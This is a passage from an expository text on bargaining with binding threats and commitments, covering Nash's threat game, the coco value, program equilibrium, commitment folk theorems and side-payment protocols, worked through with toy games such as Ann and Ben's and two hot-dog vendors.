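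This makes the outcome unusually predictable. In a repeated game, Ann and Ben could end up in any of infinitely many equilibria. In the threat game, Ann can guarantee herself 7 whatever Ben threatens, and Ben can guarantee himself 5, so neither has to guess what the other will do. Harsanyi pointed out this property of Nash's threats at the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published. Even if the threat game has more than one equilibrium, they all give the same payoffs.

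Neither player carries out their threat, because both prefer (7, 5) to (2, 0) and nothing prevents them from agreeing. But the threats must still be binding. The threat point is below both players' security levels of 3 and 1, so each would want to call off their own attack if the talks failed.

Ann's threat also earns her less in Nash's game. When only she could commit, and Ben had to take or leave her demand, she could push him almost to (11, 1). Here her threat gives her only 8, even when Ben makes none, because he can still hold out for a better deal and she would also lose from a breakdown.

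### Why they split the difference

Nash wanted to support the second stage with more than axioms. The 1950 RAND version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games* describes two ways he derived the same solution, one from axioms and the other by modeling the negotiation itself as a non-cooperative game. Game theorists call the second approach "Nash's program".

In Nash's model of the second stage, each player names the payoff they want. If the two demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they carry out their threats. This game has too many equilibria, because any division of the 12 that gives Ann at least 2 and Ben at least 0 is one. For example, Ann's best reply is to demand 11 if Ben demands 1, and 3 if he demands 9.

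Nash's remedy was to suppose that Ann and Ben are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. If Ann demands x and Ben demands y, their demands are compatible with probability h, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as x + y passes through a narrow band around 12. Ann's expected payoff is 2 + (x − 2)h. Asking for slightly more raises her payoff if the demands are compatible but makes compatibility less likely. These effects balance when x − 2 equals h divided by the rate at which h is falling. The same calculation for Ben makes y equal to the same quantity, so x − 2 = y. As the band narrows, x + y approaches 12, and the demands approach 7 and 5.

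The argument supports the equal split only if both players face the same uncertainty and name their demands simultaneously. It also assumes an umpire. In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) do without irrevocable threats. Two equally patient players meet repeatedly and can sign an enforceable contract at any time. Until they do, they choose an action in each round and collect the payoffs. This game also has a folk theorem, so almost any efficient division is possible in equilibrium.

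Abreu and Pearce then added a small chance that each player is stubborn by nature and follows some fixed bargaining strategy. A rational player can imitate this stubbornness. As the chance of real stubbornness goes to zero, each player can secure almost their full payoff from Nash's threat game by demanding that payoff in every round, accepting nothing less, and carrying out their threat from that game until they reach an agreement. If contracts can include payments, Ann would demand 7 and attack until she got it, while Ben would demand 5 and do the same. These demands add up to 12, so they would settle at once.

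This result is striking because it selects one division from the many that the folk theorem allows. However, it requires enforceable contracts and a range of stubborn types that includes one that behaves as Nash recommends. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) later developed an idea that Nash had suggested but not pursued, and reached the same solution in repeated games with contracts. They noted that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off game.

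### The coco value

With side payments, one can find the result without working through the two stages. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, called it the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. Subtract Ben's payoff from Ann's in each cell of the original game. Ann wants this difference to be as large as possible and Ben wants it to be as small as possible, so the differences form a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Every finite game of this sort has a minmax value, which is the amount that the first player can guarantee and the second can hold them to. If s is the largest total in the original game and δ is the minmax value of the difference game, then:

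- the first player gets s/2 + δ/2
- the second player gets s/2 − δ/2

For Ann and Ben, the differences are:

| | Ben stays peaceful | Ben attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stays peaceful** | 0 | −2 |
| **Ann attacks** | 4 | 2 |

Attacking is the better choice for both, so δ is 2. The payoffs are therefore (12/2 + 2/2, 12/2 − 2/2) = (7, 5).

The name comes from a way of splitting any two-player game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players get the average of their payoffs in each cell, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each player gets half the amount by which their payoff exceeds the other's. If A and B are the tables of the two players' payoffs, then

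(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

The coco value is the best cell of the cooperative part plus the minmax value of the competitive part. For Ann and Ben that is (6, 6) + (1, −1). In a game where the players' interests are identical, the second term is zero and they get the best outcome. In a zero-sum game, the first term is zero and the coco value is the ordinary minmax value. In Nash's Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player has an advantage, so the coco value is (1, 1), the cooperative outcome that the players don't reach when each acts only in self-interest.

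The formula gives the value of each player's weapon. Ann's attack would lower her payoff by 1 and Ben's by 5, which moves the difference by 4 in her favour, so the threat is worth 2 to her. Ben's attack would lower his payoff by 1 and Ann's by 3, so the threat is worth 1 to him. The result would be (8, 4) if only Ann were armed and (5, 7) if only Ben were.

Suppose that Ann gets a bigger weapon. Using it still lowers her own payoff by 1, but it lowers Ben's by 15 instead of 5. The threat point is now (2, −10), the difference is 12, and the result is (12, 0). Ann can do 10 more units of harm and her payoff rises by 5, or half a unit for each extra unit of harm. Ben now hands over everything he gets from peace. The total is still 12, and nobody attacks. Without binding threats, the bigger weapon would not have changed the outcome of a one-time encounter.

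The harm a threat would do to the player making it matters as much as the harm it would do to the other player. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) illustrates this with a game whose equilibrium payoffs are (1, 5). The first player can also reduce both payoffs to 0. Doing so would be foolish in a single encounter, but as a binding threat it changes the result to (3, 3). If carrying out the threat would leave the first player with −1 instead of 0, the result is (2.5, 3.5).

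An older method by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley misses this effect because it uses the players' security levels. It gives each player half of the largest total, adjusted by half the difference between those levels. For Ann and Ben, whose security levels are 3 and 1, this happens to give (7, 5) as well. But if attacking lowered Ann's payoff by 6 instead of 1, she would lose more than the 5 Ben loses, so only Ben would have a useful threat and the coco value would be (5, 7). Shapley's method would still give (7, 5), because Ann could still hold Ben down to 1. Shapley recognised this problem in 1953.

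Even equal security levels can hide unequal power. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, gave an example in which each player can guarantee exactly 0 and the possible payoffs look perfectly symmetrical:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The row player gets 1 more than the other player by playing Top and 1 less by playing Bottom, whatever the other player does. The row player therefore threatens to play Top, and the players divide their largest possible total, 3, as (2, 1).

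### Two hot-dog vendors

So far, binding threats have only moved payoffs from Ben to Ann, but the same theory can leave both players better off when they would otherwise waste part of the available payoff. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

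| | Second vendor at airport | Second vendor at beach |
|---|---|---|
| **First vendor at airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **First vendor at beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both go there. The first earns 300 and the second 100, for a total of 400. Together they could earn 680, which is 280 more, if the first vendor, who makes more per customer, had the beach alone.

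In the difference game, both vendors also choose the beach, where the first earns 200 more than the second. The coco value is therefore (340 + 100, 340 − 100) = (440, 240). To reach it, the first vendor works at the beach, earns 600, and pays the second 160 to work at the airport. Each ends up with 140 more than in equilibrium.

The vendors' threat is to go to the beach, which is also what they would do without an agreement. If the talks failed, neither would regret having to carry out the threat, so they need an umpire only to enforce the contract. Ann and Ben, by contrast, were already at (6, 6), so a binding agreement could not raise their total, and the umpire's power to enforce threats only changed who pays whom.

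The vendor example also shows how much a bargain can depend on whether the players can pay each other. Suppose the vendors can't, but can sign a binding agreement to toss a coin for the beach. From the same disagreement point of (300, 100), Nash's product rule gives each vendor an even chance of having the beach alone, for average payoffs of (420, 140). The first vendor gains 120 and the second only 40. Ehud Kalai's "egalitarian" rule, which makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible, gives (360, 160) instead, so each gains 60. Once the vendors can pay each other, both rules give (440, 240). All the main solutions from this literature give the same result in two-player games with side payments, which is a good argument for using the coco value in those games.

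Kalai and Kalai presented the coco value mainly as advice for an arbitrator and didn't try to show that people bargain this way. They also assumed that the players are risk-neutral in money, so a 50% chance of $200 is worth $100 to them.

### The axiom that rewards weapons

Kalai and Kalai also justified the coco value directly, with five axioms about how an arbitrator should value a game:

- **Pareto optimality.** The players' values add up to the largest total they can reach.
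- **Payoff dominance.** If one player's payoff is larger than the other's in every cell, that player's value is at least as large.
- **Shift invariance.** Adding a constant to a player's payoff in every cell adds the same constant to that player's value.
- **Redundant strategies.** Adding a strategy that is equivalent to a mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
- **Monotonicity in strategies.** Giving a player an additional strategy can't lower that player's value.

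No other way of valuing two-player games with side payments satisfies all five. (The longer paper adds a sixth axiom for players with private information.)

Monotonicity in strategies is the axiom that makes an arbitrator reward Ann for having a weapon. It requires that having more options never makes a player worse off. Ann must therefore get at least as much in the full game as she would in a version where attacking is her only option. So an arbitrator can't always ignore her weapon, even though doing so would seem to satisfy the axiom.

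Kalai and Kalai's general proof, applied to Ann and Ben, changes the game in two steps. First, Ben gains a harmless extra action that produces (7, 5) whatever Ann does. By monotonicity, his value can't fall, and the largest total is still 12, so Ann's value can't rise. Second, Ann loses the option of staying peaceful, and by monotonicity her value again can't rise. The possible payoffs are now (5, 1), (2, 0) and (7, 5), and Ann is ahead of Ben by at least 2 in all of them. Payoff dominance and shift invariance therefore require her value to exceed his by at least 2. Since the values still add up to 12, hers is at least 7. Neither change could have raised her value, so it must be at least 7 in the original game too.

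The same argument for Ben starts by giving Ann the harmless extra action and ends with Ben only able to attack. The possible payoffs are then (3, 5), (2, 0) and (7, 5), and he is never more than 2 behind. His value is therefore at least 5. Only (7, 5) meets both requirements. (The axiom about redundant strategies comes in when a player's best threat is a mixture.)

Kalai and Kalai defended monotonicity by arguing that an arbitrator should reward players for revealing more options, or at least not punish them for it. The axiom covers both options that can increase the total, such as selling hot dogs in a new place, and options that can only destroy. Their argument is persuasive for the first kind but less so for the second, and people disagree about whether a fair division should reward the power to destroy.

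Nash's 1953 axioms include nearly the same principle. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, lists two axioms that deal with threats. Under the first, removing some of a player's strategies can't raise the game's value to that player. Under the second, for a given player, there must be a way to restrict both players to one strategy each without raising the game's value to that player. In Ann and Ben's game, restricting both to attacking as their threat leaves the result at (7, 5).

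Nash equilibrium doesn't have this monotonicity property, which is why players can gain by removing their own options when nothing is binding. In the crisis described earlier, a side that visibly destroyed its means of holding back raised its equilibrium payoff from −0.2 to 1. The coco value of that crisis is (0, 0) before and after this move, so the same side would gain nothing by making it when agreements and threats are both binding. A player who can already commit to any threat doesn't need to remove options to be believed.

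### Bargaining without side payments

If Ann and Ben can't pay each other, their frontier is the single point (6, 6). Any agreement worth making gives them that outcome, so the threat point doesn't affect the result. Ann's weapon gains her nothing, even if her threats are binding, because Ben has nothing to give her. The umpire's power to enforce threats matters only if the players can make some kind of concession.

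Concessions don't have to be money. In an example of Treutlein's, players can't make payments but can choose among outcomes that favour one or the other. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b₁** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **b₂** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

The row player always does better with b₂, and the column player's best reply is a₂, so the only Nash equilibrium is (3, 3). If this were the disagreement point, Nash's product rule would select (4, 4), which is better for both.

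But the column player can do better by threatening a₃. Carrying out the threat would lower the column player's payoff by 1 from the equilibrium and the row player's by 6. The threat point is (−3, 2), and the solution becomes (2.5, 4.75). The players can reach it with a lottery that gives a three-quarters chance of (2, 5) and a one-quarter chance of (4, 4). The row player does worse than at the equilibrium, which gives 3. Ben is also worse off at (7, 5), since he would have had 6 without binding threats.

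The threats in Treutlein's example move the result from (4, 4) to (2.5, 4.75), so the row player loses 1.5 while the column player gains only 0.75. Without money, the players can't transfer payoffs one for one. Choosing threats is still a game of pure conflict, because the frontier slopes downwards and the players always end up on it. But the simple difference between their payoffs no longer measures who is winning.

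Kohlberg and Neyman (2015), in *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games*, used a method of Shapley's to handle games in which payoffs are not transferable. They multiply the players' payoffs by suitable weights, treat the weighted payoffs as transferable, and calculate the coco value. If the players can reach the result without transfers, it is a solution of the original game.

In Treutlein's example, the right weights count the column player's payoff double. The largest weighted total is then 12, at both (4, 4) and (2, 5). In the weighted difference game, the players choose b₂ and a₃, where the difference is −3 − 4 = −7. The row player gets (12 − 7)/2 = 2.5. The column player gets (12 + 7)/2 = 9.5 in doubled units, or 4.75 in the original ones. Nash's two-stage game gives the same outcome, and Kohlberg and Neyman point out that the two methods always agree for two players. With more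 than two players and no side payments, a solution still exists, but there may be several.

### More than two players

Threats become harder to analyse with three or more players, because groups can make them too. Harsanyi proposed a solution in 1963 for games with side payments. It divides the players into a group S and everyone else, and treats each side as a single player. The minmax value of the difference between the two sides' total payoffs, written δ(S), measures the group's threat power. When S contains everyone, δ(S) is the largest total that the players can reach together.

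Kohlberg and Neyman reduced Harsanyi's complicated procedure to a short formula. A player's value is found by averaging δ(S) over all groups of each size that include the player, then averaging the results over all sizes. Ann belongs to only two groups. Alone, she has a threat power of 2, and she and Ben together have 12. The average is 7, which is also her coco value.

One of their examples shows how numbers can strengthen a threat. Everyone in a group earns 1, but one member, the spoiler, can reduce everyone's payoff to 0, including their own. If the group has only two members, the threat is worthless, because the spoiler would lose as much as the other person. With four members:

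- The spoiler alone has a threat power of 0. Destroying everything is better than being behind by 1 to 3.
- With one ally, the spoiler's side has a threat power of 0, since the sides are equal.
- With two allies, it has a threat power of 2, from being ahead by 3 to 1.
- All four together can earn 4.

The average is 1.5, so the spoiler gets half a unit more than an equal share and each of the others gets 5/6. In a very large group, the spoiler gets about a quarter of everything the group produces.

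Kohlberg and Neyman had in mind officials whose approval a project needs. Two officials can together expect about 42% of the output if the project needs both approvals, but only 8.5% if either is enough, because each can undercut the other's threat. Punishing officials who block projects without good reason also reduces their share. If the expected punishment is a fraction c of the lost output, a single official's share falls from a quarter to (1 − c)²/4. For example, an expected punishment of half the lost output cuts the share to a sixteenth.

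These numbers hold only if every possible group can organise itself and commit to a joint threat, which is much less plausible for a thousand people than for two. In the model in Myerson's *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* (1978), every set of players chooses a joint threat, and a settlement rule turns all the threats into a final division. With side payments, two axioms determine a single rule.

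Groups' threats need not work like individuals' threats. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024), the players still maximise a product of gains over a disagreement point, but a group's threat only rules out outcomes that the group would reject. It doesn't change the point from which the players measure their gains. Such a threat has no effect if the group would do well enough without it.

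*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) compares two ways to extend the coco value to games that move from one situation to another. One calculates each group's threat power over the whole course of play, and the other applies the many-player formula again in each situation. The two methods can give different answers when there are three or more players. Under the second, a player who can steer the game towards valuable situations may have a local advantage, even if no group smaller than the full set of players has any threat power over the whole game.

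Rachmilevitch (2019), in *On the difficulty of extending the coco value*, proved that the five coco axioms become inconsistent with more than two players if one adds a mild requirement about dummy players. Kohlberg and Neyman therefore used a different set of axioms. Their new axiom, "balanced threats", essentially requires that all players get the same if no group has any threat power against the rest. They rejected payoff dominance as unreasonable for larger groups.

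Payoff dominance can fail when threats are binding. Suppose a bystander always earns 1, a gatekeeper always earns 0, and a trader earns 10 if the gatekeeper lets her through and 0 otherwise. The bystander earns more than the gatekeeper in every outcome, so payoff dominance would require the bystander's value to be at least as large. But Harsanyi's method gives the bystander 1 and the other two 5 each, because the gatekeeper can credibly threaten to block the trader and the bystander has nothing to bargain with.

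## Conditional commitments without an arbitrator

Nash's umpire enforces Ann and Ben's commitments and also imposes a procedure, in which both choose their threats at the same time and then bargain with those threats in place. In practice, people can often bind themselves through contracts, agents or software, but nobody sets the order of moves or the rules for reaching an agreement. In that case, Ann and Ben can still reach a total of 12 in a single encounter, but theory no longer predicts (7, 5) in particular.

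### Committing first

The simplest commitment is to a single action, whatever the other player does. It helps when two people want to coordinate but disagree about how. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018) gives the standard example of two people who each choose between a boxing match and a concert. They get (3, 1) if both choose boxing, (1, 3) if both choose the concert, and nothing if they choose differently. Whoever commits first picks their favourite, and the other picks the same.

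This sort of commitment is useless to Ann and Ben, because neither can get more than 6 without receiving a payment. Ann would benefit from a conditional commitment, which binds a player to an action that depends on what the other player does or commits to. If she commits first to attack unless Ben pays, she can push the result almost to (11, 1), while Ben can push it almost to (3, 9) if he commits first. Each therefore gets almost 8 more by committing first than by letting the other do so.

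A player who commits first can also shrink the total. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, studied a leader who commits both to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome. In their example, the leader chooses A or B and the follower chooses X, Y or Z. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Leader plays A | Leader plays B |
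|---|---|---|
| **Follower plays X** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Follower plays Y** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| **Follower plays Z** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays B and the follower plays Y, so the leader gets 0 and the follower gets 2. Suppose instead that the leader commits to play A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, and to pay the follower 1 if the outcome is B and X. The follower then expects 2/3 from each of its three options, so a tiny extra payment makes X its best choice. The leader gets about 1/3 instead of 0, but the follower gets about 2/3 instead of 2, and the total falls from 2 to 1.

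### Committing at the same time

Often neither player can move first. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) studied what two players can achieve if both commit simultaneously before they play. If each must either commit to a single action or stay fully flexible, they can reach only one of the original Nash equilibria or an outcome that would also arise if one of them moved first.

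Bade and colleagues therefore let the players rule out some actions and keep the rest, like a general who burns a bridge behind his troops or a candidate who promises not to raise taxes by more than a certain percentage. Their results cover two-player games in which each action is a number from an interval, such as a tax rate, and each player's payoff has a single peak as their own action varies. (Ann and Ben's game is not of this type.)

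In every outcome the players can reach this way, at least one of them is making a best reply to the other, even counting the actions they ruled out. If neither were, each would be at the edge of the range they had left themselves. Either could then gain by shifting that edge slightly towards their best reply, because the other, still stuck at their own edge, would not react. One player therefore in effect leads and the other follows, and the outcome is almost always inefficient. It can still be better than the original equilibrium. For example, two countries competing for mobile capital can moderate a race to the bottom in tax rates. Adding more rounds of commitment doesn't enlarge the set of possible outcomes.

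In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ruling out actions doesn't help. In Nash's version, if one player rules out switching, the other can still switch, which leaves the first with −10. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also notes that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game. Each player would like to commit to cooperating on the condition that the other does too.

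### Programs that read each other

Such a commitment is hard to make precise when both players act at once. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices keeps both promises. If two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each commit to doing whatever the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the commitments. If one commits to match and the other to do the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. Nigel Howard's theory of metagames (1971) avoided these problems with an infinite hierarchy of rules, each level reacting to the one below, but it found few applications.

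A simpler solution is to make each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on their action. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, did this with computer programs, an idea that van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard. Each player submits a program that chooses their action. Because programs are also text, each one can read the other before choosing.

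For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it in Nash's version of the game, each gets 1. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most −1. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, so the pair is called a program equilibrium.

Ann and Ben can use the same trick. Suppose they can make payments through their programs and both submit this one:

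```
If the other program is identical to this one:
    stay peaceful
    if this is Ben's program, pay Ann 3
Otherwise:
    attack and pay nothing
```

The programs match, so both stay peaceful, Ben pays 3, and the result is (9, 3). Neither gains by switching to another program:

- If only Ann switches, Ben's program attacks and pays her nothing, so she gets at most 3.
- If only Ben switches, Ann's program attacks and pays him nothing, so he gets at most 1.

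Ann can't call the attack off once she has submitted her program, so her threat is credible even in a single encounter.

The program also works with payments other than 3. If Ben pays Ann t, with a negative t meaning that Ann pays Ben, the result is (6 + t, 6 − t). Ann has no reason to switch as long as 6 + t is at least 3, and Ben has none as long as 6 − t is at least 1. Any t from −3 to 5 works, which gives every division of the 12 from (3, 9) to (11, 1).

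### The commitment folk theorem

Tennenholtz proved a similar result for games in general. Programs can support any payoffs that the players can produce by randomising independently, provided that each player gets at least their security level. If someone submits a different program, the others hold that player down to this level.

Players who randomise independently sometimes can't reach the frontier. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two players each choose to fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. If they tossed a coin to decide who fights, each would average 5. If each randomises separately, they will sometimes both fight or both give way, and the most that both can average is 3.125.

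Kalai and colleagues closed this gap with their commitment folk theorem. They proved that every finite two-player game has a set of commitment devices whose equilibria produce every combination of average payoffs that meets two requirements: the players can reach it, using joint lotteries if necessary, and each player gets at least their security level. These are essentially the same payoffs as in the folk theorem for repeated games, but here the players play the game only once.

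In the proof, each player submits a proposed lottery over the cells of the game, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two lotteries match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw a cell from the lottery. As long as one player picks their number at random, the other can't bias the draw. If the lotteries don't match, each device plays its player's fallback action, chosen to keep the other player's payoff low.

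The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The players know each other's payoffs.
- Their commitments are irrevocable, and each device can respond to the other player's device.
- Every pair of devices leads to a definite action for each player, which excludes promises like those of the two shops.

Kalai and colleagues also required the devices to be voluntary. A player can always decline to commit and choose an action directly, and the other player's device can't condition its response on that action. This gives Ben very little protection against coercion. If he declines to submit a program, Ann's program will attack him, and he gets at most 1.

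Side payments give each player infinitely many strategies, since a payment can be any amount, but Kalai and colleagues note that the extension to infinite strategy sets is straightforward. With payments, Ann and Ben can reach any outcome where Ann gets at least 3, Ben gets at least 1, and the total is at most 12. These outcomes include all the divisions from (3, 9) to (11, 1), but also many wasteful ones. For example, matching programs could have Ann attack while Ben stays peaceful and neither pays, which gives (5, 1). If Ann submitted any other program, Ben's program would have him attack, and she would get at most 3. Ben can't get more than 1 by switching either.

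An even worse equilibrium is possible. Suppose that when the programs match, Ann attacks for certain, Ben attacks with probability one half, and Ann pays Ben 0.5. Their average payoffs are then (3, 1), exactly their security levels, so neither can gain by switching. They lose 8 of the 12 they could have had. (They can't do worse than this in equilibrium, because the total must cover both security levels.)

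Binding commitment therefore lets players reach any point on the frontier in a single encounter, even in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where self-interest alone leads to an outcome off the frontier. But it doesn't ensure that they get there or determine how they divide the total if they do.

### Settling on the same program

Kalai and colleagues acknowledged that having so many equilibria creates a coordination problem. They compared it to a property sale in which the buyer and seller can each sign any of many contracts, but the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They would almost certainly fail without talking, but would probably succeed with even non-binding talk, as people do in real property sales. Talk doesn't remove the conflict over which contract to sign, though, and failing to coordinate can lead to large losses. If Ann submits the program above and Ben submits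 a version in which nobody pays, both programs attack and the result is (2, 0).

Tennenholtz's programs are especially strict, since a difference of one character between the two players' programs triggers the punishment. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these equilibria "very brittle". They study programs that run the other player's program instead of comparing its text, and that therefore respond in the same way to any two programs that act the same. Both approaches require players to disclose how they will decide, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* points out that this may be impractical.

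*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to players with private information, but only for payoffs that give nobody a reason to misrepresent what they know. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* partly addresses this restriction by letting players commit to reveal their information conditionally, which makes efficient outcomes possible again under certain assumptions.

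Another approach is to limit which commitments are available. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough one, or act without a lawyer. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other spouse does, so cooperation is easy to reach.

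Xiong asked whether a planner who doesn't know the details of the game could design a procedure that produces efficient outcomes. His protocol has a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the players take turns proposing what they will commit to, and then each accepts or rejects the whole package. If everyone accepts, the package becomes binding. If anyone rejects it, the players go on to the next round, or play without commitments if no rounds are left.

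Adding a round can't hurt anyone, because any player can reject the first package and get what the shorter protocol would have given them. Xiong proved that as long as the outcome is inefficient, adding rounds eventually makes the players better off. Since payoffs in a finite game can't rise forever, the players reach the Pareto frontier after enough rounds. If players are indifferent between two outcomes only when everyone else is too, every subgame perfect equilibrium is then efficient; otherwise, at least one is.

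Under such a protocol, Ann and Ben would stay at (6, 6), since either could reject every package and get 6 by playing without commitments. The veto gives Ben protection that the freedom not to commit does not, because Ann's threat takes effect only if he agrees to it. But he loses this protection if Ann can bind herself outside the protocol, for example by committing beforehand to attack unless he accepts her package.

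### Why promises to pay can backfire

Perhaps players would do better if they could promise rewards but not threaten harm. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on an efficient outcome, because anyone who suffers from another's action can pay them to change it. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, published in a journal in 2005), Jackson and Wilkie tested this argument in a model where, before a game, players simultaneously make binding promises about what they will pay the others in each possible outcome. Everyone sees all the promises and then plays the game with the new payoffs.

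One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two people can each contribute a unit of a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3.

| | Second player contributes | Second player doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **First player contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **First player doesn't** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. If both contribute, the payments cancel out and each gets 2. If only one contributes, the other gets 4 but has to pay 2, and so gains nothing by not contributing. Contributing is now an equilibrium, as Coase's argument suggests.

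But selfish players would not make these promises. If the first player makes that promise, the second can instead promise to hand back the 2 whenever they receive it, and to pay 1.1 if the first player contributes alone. The second player then does better by not contributing, whatever the first does. The first player gets 0.1 by contributing and 0 by not contributing, and so contributes. The second player ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, while the total falls from 4 to 3.

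Jackson and Wilkie found that promises fail to produce efficiency in a range of games, including voluntary contributions to public goods. This happens because players use promises to shift the outcome in their own favour, even though the model has no hidden information, costly contracts or weak enforcement. In some games that start with an efficient equilibrium, every equilibrium becomes inefficient once players can make promises.

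A promise can even do the work of a threat, as in an example from Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

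The highest total payoff is 3, when only the first driver swerves. Suppose the first driver promises to pay the second 20 if that happens. The first driver would then get −19 from swerving while the second goes straight, which is worse than a crash. Going straight is now the first driver's best choice whatever the second does, so the second swerves. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1 without having to pay the 20, and the total falls to 2.

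Ann and Ben are less vulnerable to this problem. If neither promises anything, Ann can't gain by making a promise, because she can't get more than 6 unless Ben pays her. The same is true for Ben, so (6, 6) remains an equilibrium.

The result also depends on which promises are possible and when players make them. Earlier research found that promises to match other people's donations can lead to efficient contributions. Jackson and Wilkie explained that matching works because players in those models can make only certain kinds of promises, and that players would often prefer to make others. Their results are more favourable to efficiency when there are three or more players. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that efficient outcomes of a certain type are easier to sustain when two players take turns making promises than when both promise at once.

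### Small steps that everyone approves

Geffner and colleagues restored efficiency by limiting how much players can promise at a time. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Each player promises payments for each possible outcome, up to a small cap per outcome. The money can go to other players, or the player can promise to destroy it.
2. Everyone sees the promises, which are binding and change the payoffs of the game.
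3. The players vote on whether to make another round of promises. They continue only if everyone agrees.
4. Once anyone votes to stop, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get (0, 0) if both choose A, (10, −3) if both choose B, and (−2, −2) if they choose differently. The only equilibrium is for both to choose A, although they would have a total of 7 to share if both chose B. If the first player could make a single promise to pay any amount, they would offer 1, which is just enough to make both choosing B an equilibrium. The second player would then get −2, which is worse than the 0 they would get without the promise.

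With a cap of 1 per round, the players can reach (4, 3). The first player promises to pay 1 if both choose B, and adds another 1 in each of the next five rounds. Both players then choose B. If either player deviates, they stop making promises and both play A. The cap ensures that mutual A is still an equilibrium after any one round of unexpected promises, so neither player can escape the punishment. The first player therefore prefers to keep adding to the payment and get 4, because stopping early would lead to 0.

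The general theorem applies to any Nash equilibrium of a finite game and any division of the largest possible total that gives every player strictly more than that equilibrium does. For some cap, the protocol has a subgame perfect equilibrium that produces exactly this division. In a related theorem, players can destroy money but not pay each other, and they can still reach any outcome that is strictly better for everyone than the original equilibrium.

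The theorem requires the original equilibrium to be "non-degenerate", roughly meaning that a small change in payoffs can't make it disappear. Most equilibria meet this condition. When one doesn't, a player may be able to eliminate it with a single tiny promise and force everyone into a different equilibrium. The players must also know all the payoffs. The cap may have to be very small, and a smaller cap means more rounds, but Geffner and colleagues give no practical estimate of how small.

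Small steps help here, although Bade and colleagues found that they don't in an earlier model. In that model, the players could not pay each other, could go as far as they liked in one step, and could not stop the process. Here, the cap and the vote keep the punishment available throughout.

The two hot-dog vendors earn (300, 100) when each acts alone and could earn 680 together. With a small enough cap, the protocol can support every division of the 680 that gives the first vendor more than 300 and the second more than 100, but it doesn't choose among them. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal split of the gain, which would give the vendors (440, 240), the same as the coco value.

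Ann and Ben gain nothing from the theorem, since no division of the 12 gives both of them more than 6. But the protocol also protects them from extortion. If the cap is below 1, the promises one player can make in a single round are too small to make attacking worthwhile for either of them. Each can therefore promise nothing, vote to stop after the first round, and get at least 6. Since the total can't exceed 12, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives (6, 6), provided that neither can commit to an attack in some other way.

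## Incompatible commitments and executed threats

If Ann and Ben can both commit to attacks, and neither sees the other's commitment in time to adjust, they may make demands that no division of the 12 can satisfy and then carry out threats that both regret.

### Hard and soft demands

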